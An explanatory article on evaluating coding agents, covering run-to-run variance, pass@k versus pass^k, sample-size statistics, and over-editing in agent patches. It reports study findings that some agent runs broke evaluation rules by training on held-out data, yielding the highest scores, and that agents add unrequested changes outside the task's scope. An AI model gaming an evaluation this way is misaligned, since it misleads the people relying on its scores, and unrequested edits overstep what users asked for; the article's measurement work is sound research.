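In the R2E-Gym harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). If every task had had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The agent therefore solved some tasks reliably and others almost never, but on many tasks the result varied between attempts.

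An agent's average score can stay almost constant from run to run while the tasks it solves change. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs with GPT-4 on a 300-task version of SWE-bench all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run. The average is steady because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. Even if an agent had an independent 70% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points between runs.

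Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found the same pattern in everyday programming work. Their benchmark has 16 scenarios, each with two simulated users, one neutral and one irritable, which makes 32 test points. They ran GLM-5.1 five times. Its overall quality index averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9, but its results on the automatic checks varied widely:

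| Runs passed, out of five | Test points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Half of the test points were flaky, meaning the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. The average pass rate for a single run (pass@1) was 72.5%. The agent passed at least one of five runs on 96.9% of test points (pass@5) and all five on 46.9% (pass^5). Podivilov and colleagues chose a mid-range model to expose this variation, so the strongest models may be steadier.

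The best agents of spring 2026 were also inconsistent on harder work. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave each agent three attempts at each of 284 tasks, which involved answering questions about a codebase, writing tests or reorganising code.

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% |
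| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 25.2% | 13.9% |

Scores fell two- to threefold from pass@3 (at least one of three runs succeeds) to pass^3 (all three succeed). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 differed by about 3 points in pass@1, the average success rate of a single run, but by more than 8 in pass^3, so pass@1 understated the difference for anyone who needs every run to work.

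Some of the inconsistency could come from the grading, since a language model judged whether each solution met a list of criteria. When Raghavendra and colleagues had a judge grade the same 30 answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the criteria. Grading is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop.

Agents can be especially inconsistent on difficult tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on planning and optimisation problems. Over three runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code solved 18 of 32 easy tasks at least once and 7 in all three. It solved 11 of 34 hard tasks at least once, but only 1 in all three.

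### Why identical runs diverge

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical runs. In practice, tiny rounding differences in a server's calculations can change which token is most probable, and these differences can depend on how the server groups requests.

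A single different token can change whether a run succeeds. In a Django task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens in two runs at temperature 0. In one run, it then wrote "Let me search", searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. In the other, it wrote "Let me check", searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

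Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0 did not reduce the variation between benchmark scores in any of their six pairings of a model and harness. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development, compared pairs of runs at temperature 0. The result changed between pass and fail on 11.5% of tasks for one model and 12.7% for another.

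### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues scored each configuration ten times, and the highest and lowest scores for each differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A 2- or 3-point gain may therefore be due to chance if a developer runs the old and new agents only once each.

The number of runs needed to detect a real gain depends on its size, Δ, and on the standard deviation between runs, σ:

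runs per agent ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real gain of size Δ. With the study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 2 × (2.8 × 1.5/2)² = 8.8 runs, which rounds up to 9. A 1-point gain takes 36 runs, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

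A run here is one pass through the whole benchmark, so detecting a 1-point gain between two agents takes 36,000 attempts at individual tasks. The number of runs needed to detect that gain depends heavily on σ, ranging from 8 per agent at the lowest σ in the study to 51 at the highest.

Some newer models may need fewer runs. On *EvoWeb* (2026), which has agents build and change web applications, Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs. The standard deviation was about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the 0.001 gap between their grades could easily be due to chance. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

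To find out whether a gain would hold on other tasks, an evaluator needs to test more tasks rather than repeat runs on the same ones. Jarmak recommends comparing two agents task by task, because both tend to find the same tasks hard. Suppose agent A solves 60% of 500 tasks and agent B solves 63%. If an evaluator treats the results as unrelated, the 3-point difference has a typical error of about 3.1 points. If the agents' results have a correlation of 0.7, comparing them task by task reduces the error to about 1.7 points. This works only if both agents face the same tasks under the same conditions.

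A team choosing an agent for one particular job faces a similar problem. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored the result by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They combined three harnesses with two open models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

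Among runs that followed the rules, the best pairing of model and harness had an average AUC 0.0095 higher than the worst. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was larger, at 0.0107. With three runs of each, the weaker of two harnesses on the same model scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the largest difference observed between two harnesses on the same model would take about 66 runs of each.

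### Tests are not attempts

The pass@k formula takes the number of separate attempts and the number that succeeded. An evaluator can also get a misleading result by entering the number of tests and the number passed instead, as *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows.

Suppose one program passes 4 of its 10 tests and another passes 2 of its 5. Both pass 40% of their tests, and both fail their task. If the evaluator treats each test as an attempt, the results are:

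- **First program:** pass@5 = 1 − C(6, 5) / C(10, 5) = 0.976
- **Second program:** pass@5 = 1.000, because only three tests failed and any five must therefore include a pass

Two failed attempts appear almost perfect, and the second program scores higher only because it has fewer tests. A program's tests all run the same code, so they cannot show what the agent would write on another attempt. With one attempt per task, an evaluator can estimate pass@1 but not pass@5.

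In simulated data, the mistake raised scores from between 0 and 0.12 to about 0.96 or higher. Jiang and colleagues describe the mistake as current practice but demonstrate it only in their own evaluation framework, so it is unclear how common it is. They also ran Claude Code once on each of five real SWE-bench Verified tasks. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but resolved only one task.

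The measure they propose instead, reliability@k, is easy to misunderstand because it applies the pass@k formula to separate attempts, so it still estimates the chance of at least one success. An agent that succeeds in 4 of 8 runs has a reliability@5 of 1, because any five of those runs include a success. Its pass^5, which estimates the chance that all five runs succeed, is 0 because only four runs succeeded.

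### When varied attempts help

Variation between attempts is useful if someone can recognise a good result. With five attempts per task, DeepSWE-preview's success rate in R2E-Gym would rise from 34.4% to 52.9% if a checker always picked out a correct patch when there was one. The rate would still be 34.4% if a user took one of the five at random, and it would be 15.5% if a job required all five runs to work.

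Choosing the best of several runs can improve results even when there are too few runs to rank agents. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka discarded attempts that broke the rules, then chose the one that scored highest on data the agent could use. On hidden data, choosing from three attempts raised the median AUC by 0.0081 over a single attempt, and choosing from ten raised it by 0.0136. Most of the benefit came from avoiding poor results. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile of AUC by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

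Discarding the attempts that broke the rules was important because they included the seven highest scores in the study. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, either by training on data that the agents could use only for evaluation or by using information from the whole batch of flights they were scoring. At that rate, ten attempts have roughly a 28% chance of including at least one that breaks the rules, and a checker that selects only by score may well choose it.

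If people use the output of every run, variation between runs is a disadvantage. An agent that updates a company's software every night without review needs a high pass^k, because a later success does not undo an earlier failure. Jarmak suggests that teams set k according to how serious a failure would be and their budget for testing.

Grader mistakes also matter more under a strict requirement. Suppose a team releases a new version of its agent only if it passes all three runs of each of ten tasks, and the grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct solutions. Even a perfect agent would fail this check about 26% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰).

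### Agents that fail consistently

Low variation can mean that results are consistently poor. In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve code without changing what it does, for example by adding documentation or handling errors better. GPT-4.1 in the Mini-SWE harness had the same results in all five runs. Only 4.8% of its valid outputs preserved the behaviour of the original code, and its average improvement was zero every time.

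Some measures of consistency would give such an agent a high score. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define outcome consistency for one task as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that solves every task 70% of the time scores 0.16, while one that never solves anything scores 1. Pass^k gives the second agent zero, but a low pass^k does not show whether an agent is inconsistent or simply cannot do the work. An evaluator therefore needs the average success rate alongside either measure.

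Rabanser and colleagues include this score in a reliability profile of 12 measures, which cover four properties:

- **Consistency:** whether results, actions and costs are similar from run to run.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rewords the request.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its chance of success.
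- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results.

An imperfect agent can be much easier to use if its failures are predictable. If it always solves the same 70% of tasks, its confidence estimates could identify those tasks in advance. But if it has a 70% chance of solving each task, an accurate estimate is 70% every time, which doesn't help the user decide which results to check.

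Rabanser and colleagues found, across 15 models and two benchmarks, that recent gains in accuracy had improved reliability only slightly. The study dates from February 2026, so it does not cover the latest models. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two properties for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory: how well the agents recover from faults, and how well people can govern them.

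Runs with the same result can also differ in how the agent reached it. A different paper also titled *AgentLens* (2026) classed 10.7% of passing runs on a set of SWE-bench Verified tasks as lucky passes, in which the agent retried blindly, broke working code, skipped checks or worked in a disorderly way. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models.

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but report safety separately. If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaved safely in 99% of runs and caused a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a high overall score.

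## Restraint and the size of the output

An agent can succeed on every run and still return a larger change than the user wanted. Restraint means changing only what the task needs, and changing nothing when the code is already correct. Extra changes take time to review and can alter behaviour in ways the user didn't ask for.

Patch size is an imperfect guide to restraint, because a task may need all 500 lines of a long patch, and two lines of a four-line patch may be unnecessary. Researchers therefore measure both patch length and the number of unneeded edits, which are parts of a patch that can be removed without making any grading test fail.

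### When no change is due

Suppose a user reports that `spread` returns 0 for `[4, 4, 4]` and calls this a bug. The result is correct, because the largest and smallest numbers are equal. A restrained agent would explain this and leave the code alone, since changing the result would break the function.

SWE-bench gives no credit for leaving the code unchanged, because every task has at least one test that fails on the old code. A benchmark for this kind of restraint would need to mix false bug reports with real ones, since an agent that never changed anything would get a perfect score if every report were false.

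In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) trained RECAP, a tool that shortens finished patches, partly on 1,643 patches that developers had written for GitHub issues. For 328 of these, the input and the desired output were identical, so that the model would learn to leave a concise patch alone. This skill is related to recognising that an issue needs no patch, but it is narrower.

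### Testing a patch block by block

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, looked for unneeded edits in 7,660 patches that had passed their grading tests. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. The patches came from 18 models, all running in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness. The method has five steps:

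1. Split the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. A new or deleted file counts as one block.
2. Label each block as code, tests, documentation, configuration, or comments and formatting.
3. Undo one block, leave the rest of the patch in place, and rerun the grading tests.
4. Count the block as needed if a test now fails, and as unneeded if they all still pass.
5. Restore the block and repeat the process with the next one.

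The measure for each patch is

necessity = needed blocks / all blocks

In the paper's example, the function `parse_date` crashes on an empty string when it should return nothing. An agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, an input type check, a debug logging line, and a renamed variable. The tests fail only when the researchers undo the fix, so the patch's necessity is 1/4.

Undoing one block at a time can misidentify which blocks are needed. If two blocks each prevent the same crash, removing either one alone makes no test fail, so both look unneeded even though the program needs one of them. A useless helper function and the line that calls it may also both look needed, because removing only the helper makes the program crash.

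Goel and colleagues graded the developers' own patches in the same way. Developers also write code that no test requires, so agents should be judged on whether they write more of it than developers do.

### Longer patches with more tests

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed more than twice as many lines as the developers, but test code accounts for most of the difference.

| Lines counted in the agents' patches | Ratio to the developers' patches |
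|---|---|
| All files | 2.33 |
| All files except tests | 1.09 |
| Code only | 0.86 |

The first ratio exaggerates the difference, because it counts the agents' tests but not the tests that the developers wrote for the same fixes.

The researchers define "extra edits" as all the agents' changes to tests, plus every other block that proved unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of these extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and the rest were comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are to build new features, 58% were code and 26% were tests.

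A reviewer may welcome the added tests. When the researchers put small artificial bugs into the patched code, as in mutation testing, the agents' tests caught 68% of them and the benchmark's own tests caught 77%. About 5% of the bugs were caught only by the agents' tests. Counting every added test as an unneeded edit would therefore penalise agents for useful work.

For code alone, the average necessity on SWE-bench Verified was 88.7% for agents and 86.4% for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, and four showed no clear difference. The other three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more. On DeepSWE, agents averaged 79.7% and developers 78.5%, which is not a clear difference.

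These averages mean that about 11% of the code blocks in a typical agent's patch were unneeded. Pooling the blocks from all the patches raises the figure to about 26%, because large patches contain more of the unneeded code. Suppose nine patches have one needed block each, and a tenth has ten blocks, five of them unneeded. The average share per patch is 5%, but 5 of the 19 blocks, or 26%, are unneeded. More than half of the agents' patches had only one code block, which always counts as needed because undoing it brings back the original bug. The pooled figure for developers is 33%, so agents had a smaller share of unneeded blocks than developers by either measure.

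### Why a guard for a rare input looks unneeded

A block can be essential to the task and still look unneeded. Suppose an agent adds the two middle lines of this function to stop it crashing on an empty list:

```python
def spread(xs):
    if not xs:
        return 0
    return max(xs) - min(xs)
```

The three visible tests for `spread` use only non-empty lists. They still pass if a researcher removes the two-line guard, so the guard counts as unneeded. It would count as needed if a test used an empty list. The method therefore measures only what the tests require, and the user may need more than that.

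To see how often this happened, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write extra inputs for code blocks that had seemed unneeded, much as PatchDiff does for whole patches. They ran these inputs on the agent's full patch, that patch without the block, and the developers' patch. Removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases. The table shows which version the developers' patch resembled.

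| Behaviour of the developers' patch | Share of the 3,559 blocks checked |
|---|---|
| Same as the agent's full patch | 35.5% |
| Same as the patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Mixed, or different from both | 8.5% |
| Removing the block made no difference | 11.5% |

The blocks in the first row do something the developers also chose to do, although no grading test checks it. The second row contains behaviour changes the developers did not make, about one for every four patches in the study.

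The researchers then applied a stricter check, which also counts a block as needed if it produces the same behaviour as the developers' patch. This reversed the comparison between agents and developers. A third check, which counts any change in behaviour as needed, reversed it again.

| A block is needed if removing it ... | Agents | Developers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 |
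| makes a test fail or loses behaviour that the developers' patch has | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 |
| makes a test fail or changes behaviour at all | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 |

The second check favours developers because it uses their patch as the standard. A developer's block that affects behaviour always matches that patch, so the check can count a developer's block as unnecessary only if it has no detectable effect. An agent's block that affects behaviour passes only if the developers happened to make the same choice. The check is reasonable if the developers' patch defines what the user wanted, but some of the agents' additional behaviour may be useful. Whether agents over-edit more than people therefore depends on who decides what was needed, and no reviewers have yet labelled the blocks in this study.

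### Why studies disagree about patch length

Other studies of SWE-bench Verified also find long patches. Luo and colleagues examined 28 systems from its public leaderboard in November 2025 and compared each successful patch with the developers' own. For the median system, the average patch changed 122% more lines and edited 13% more files than the developers' patch. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that agents' patches are consistently longer than developers' and argue that this makes the work hard for people to verify.

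Some of these averages depend heavily on leftover files. For one system built on GLM 4.6, the average patch was about 150 times as long as the developers' version, but 320 of its 341 successful patches included changes to tests or scripts for reproducing the bug. The four systems with the longest patches were also the four that most often included such files.

Tests and scripts may not fully explain the leaderboard study's findings, because the median system's patches also increased cyclomatic complexity (a count of the separate paths through the code) by 44% more than the developers' patches did. Many of those systems used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may write more concise code.

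Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *SWE-CI*. All 20 models changed fewer lines than the human developers on the tasks the models solved. The benchmark has 100 tasks, each covering a long stretch of a real project's history. An agent starts from the old version and has up to 20 rounds to make the code pass the later version's tests.

The results are compatible because the studies count different work. In *SWE-CI*, agents may not edit tests and are told to make only necessary changes. Test edits were the largest part of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified. The human work in *SWE-CI* covers an average of 71 successive changes over 233 days, which could include reorganisation and other work that no test requires. In SWE-bench Verified, the developers' patch is usually a short fix for one issue. When Goel and colleagues counted only code, they too found that agents changed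 slightly fewer lines than developers.

Shorter patches were not simpler in *SWE-CI*. Fifteen of the 20 models beat the developers on a check of surface style, such as line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account. Chen and colleagues suggest that the developers used their additional lines to improve the code's structure. This is plausible, but the study does not separate those lines from unrelated work done in the same months.

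### Where the extra code comes from

This version of `spread` is correct for every list of whole numbers but longer than it needs to be:

```python
def spread(xs):
    if xs is None:
        return 0
    if len(xs) == 0:
        return 0
    largest = max(xs)
    smallest = min(xs)
    result = largest - smallest
    return result
```

The last four lines are verbose because one line could replace them. The first check is defensive code, which protects against an input that the task does not allow. If a mistake elsewhere in the program passes `None` instead of a list, the check makes the function return 0 without an error. Without the check, `len(xs)` would raise an error that reveals the mistake.

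Scope creep, or changing things outside the request, is another source of extra code. Goel and colleagues found that 43% of the code blocks they flagged as unneeded were outside the functions the developers had changed. The rest were inside those functions but added behaviour nobody had requested, or guards that had no effect.

Little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. The researchers replayed each agent's work to find the step at which it wrote each block. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring the code, reproducing the bug or testing an idea. The agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks as part of the fix and another 11% while revising it. A harness that automatically deleted debugging code would therefore remove few of these blocks.

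Training may encourage models to write longer outputs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews evidence that a common form of training on human preferences rewards longer answers, and that a popular reinforcement learning method lengthens wrong ones. Neither line of research measured code quality, so these training methods are only a possible cause of bloated patches.

### Asking for smaller patches

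Explicit requests for minimal changes were not associated with shorter patches in the 28 leaderboard systems that Luo and colleagues compared. Systems whose instructions included such a request produced patches 209% longer than the developers', compared with 191% for systems with no such request. Systems whose instructions only hinted at this had the shortest patches, at 50% longer than the developers'.

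The systems in this comparison also differed in their models and designs, so it cannot isolate the effect of the request. Teams may have added the request because their systems wrote long patches. Other features of the systems were more strongly associated with length. Systems that repeatedly revised their work wrote patches 406% longer than those of human developers, while the other systems' patches were 96% longer. Systems that selected context according to the code's structure wrote much shorter patches than those that supplied a fixed amount of surrounding text.

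Kadam tested instructions more directly by running ten methods for improving code on four models. On every model, asking for high-quality code in a single attempt increased the number of maintainability problems that automatic analysers found. But instructions can work better on smaller tasks. Goel and colleagues cite studies of single functions in which telling a model to preserve the existing code reduced over-editing.

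### Growth over repeated extensions

A little unnecessary code in one patch may do no harm, but later changes have to work around it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own programs several times. At each step, the agent gets a new specification and the code from the previous step, but no record of its earlier reasoning.

One task is to build a tool that searches source code, starting with only Python files. Later steps add, in order, support for JavaScript and C++, structural pattern searches, automatic corrections, and support for three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout its first version can pass every test at that step but must rewrite much of the program at the next. By the last step, one agent had put most of the logic into a single 117-line function.

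The benchmark measures two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are either duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. The researchers give each function a mass,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

and divide the total mass of all functions with a complexity above 10 by the mass of the whole program.

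Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160 and the others have 4 × 5 = 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%. An agent then adds a feature with five branches. If it puts the branches in the large function, that function grows to a complexity of 21 and 121 lines, and erosion rises to 231/311, or 74%. If it writes a separate function with a complexity of 6 and 25 lines, erosion falls to 160/270, or 59%, though both programs may pass the same tests.

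In the benchmark's first version, from March, verbosity rose during 90% of the attempts and erosion rose during 80%. Code in 20 human-maintained projects stayed about the same over time. Instructions to write clean code lowered both measures at the start, but the code then got worse at the same rate as without them.

Kadam cites newer results from the same benchmark, in which agents' code is 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as code in 473 open-source projects. These ratios compare small tools that the agents wrote from scratch with established software. The change over successive steps is better evidence because it compares each program with its own earlier versions.

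### What maintainers reject

Tests and line counts cannot show whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by AI models, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted 68% of them, although the projects had already merged all 47.

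To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others were rejected for poor code quality, which includes both verbose code and departures from a project's conventions, so the study does not show how often size alone led to rejection. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no model could respond to the reviews, though a human contributor normally would. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

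FrontierCode makes such judgements part of the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scope check that can limit which files a patch changes, how many lines it adds, or which part of a file it touches. If a maintainer makes this check one of a task's essential criteria, a patch that breaks the limits scores zero.

One task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that handles every warning a program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output was correct, but the patch failed an essential criterion. If a developer later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the new destination. The smaller change was not better here, because the maintainer wanted the new function to replace more of the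 old code.

FrontierCode 2.0 puts more weight on such omissions. Cognition added 43% more essential criteria, with an emphasis on thoroughness, and chose tasks whose reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Because the tasks and criteria changed together, it is unclear how much of each drop was due to insufficient thoroughness. The overall score does not show whether a model lost points for changing too much or too little.

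Cognition makes Devin and therefore has a commercial interest in how people judge coding agents. The scores in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* listing also come from Cognition, so they are not an independent check.

### Restraint and the ability to solve tasks

A model that solves more tasks does not necessarily write less unneeded code. Goel and colleagues ranked the models by resolve rate and by code necessity, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one reversed the other.

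On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved about the same share of tasks, 80.6% and 81.4%, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per solved task, compared with 0.34 for Claude.

On DeepSWE, the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. The stronger models also solved harder tasks, which may call for larger patches, but the correlation was still −0.52 after adjusting for this.

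Greater care could produce the same pattern, because a model that handles many unusual cases may solve more tasks and will also write more guards that no test covers. The researchers did not apply their stricter check to DeepSWE, so they cannot tell these guards from code that serves no purpose. A developer who rewarded models for a high necessity score on these tests might teach them to leave out useful guards.

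### Removing unneeded code afterwards

Another approach is to let the agent finish and then trim its patch. The grading tests would not be available in real use, so Goel and colleagues compared three methods that don't use them. In the table, the removed blocks are judged by the stricter check.

| Method | Patches | Code blocks removed | Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | Share of unneeded blocks removed | Patches that still pass |
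|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the agent's own tests first pass | 3,031 | 150 | not measured | not measured | 97.3% |
| Ask a model to justify every block | 6,345 | 1,238 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Remove each block if the available tests still pass | 2,495 | 863 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

Stopping early hardly helped, because most of the unneeded code was already in the patch when the agent's tests first passed. Asking for a justification rarely broke anything but left nearly two-thirds of the unneeded code in place.

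The third method, pruning, uses the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones. It removed 67% of the unneeded code, and 89% of the patches still worked. But it removed more needed blocks (about 460) than unneeded ones (about 400). Most of the needed blocks it removed were for behaviour that none of the available tests covered. It would also delete the guard from `spread` if nobody had written a test for the empty list.

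The 89% figure makes pruning look safer than it was. The method never removes a patch's last code block, so it could not change the 1,468 patches that had only one. If all of those still worked, pruning broke roughly 270 of the other 1,027, or about a quarter of the patches it could change. Removing only the blocks that both pruning and the model's own review had marked was much safer. After this, 98.3% of patches still passed, but this removed only 27% of the unneeded code.

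RECAP rewrites a patch instead of deleting blocks from it. Luo and colleagues applied it to patches from four systems, which were on average 242% longer than the developers' patches. RECAP reduced the excess to 4% without using any tests. SWE-agent, which had the longest patches, also resolved 24 more tasks. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same material and asked it to rewrite the patches, each system lost 29 to 44 of its solved tasks.

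A specially trained model can therefore make patches much shorter and still pass a benchmark's tests. The results do not show whether it kept checks for rare inputs, because the researchers judged correctness by those tests, and a patch that lost an untested check would still pass.
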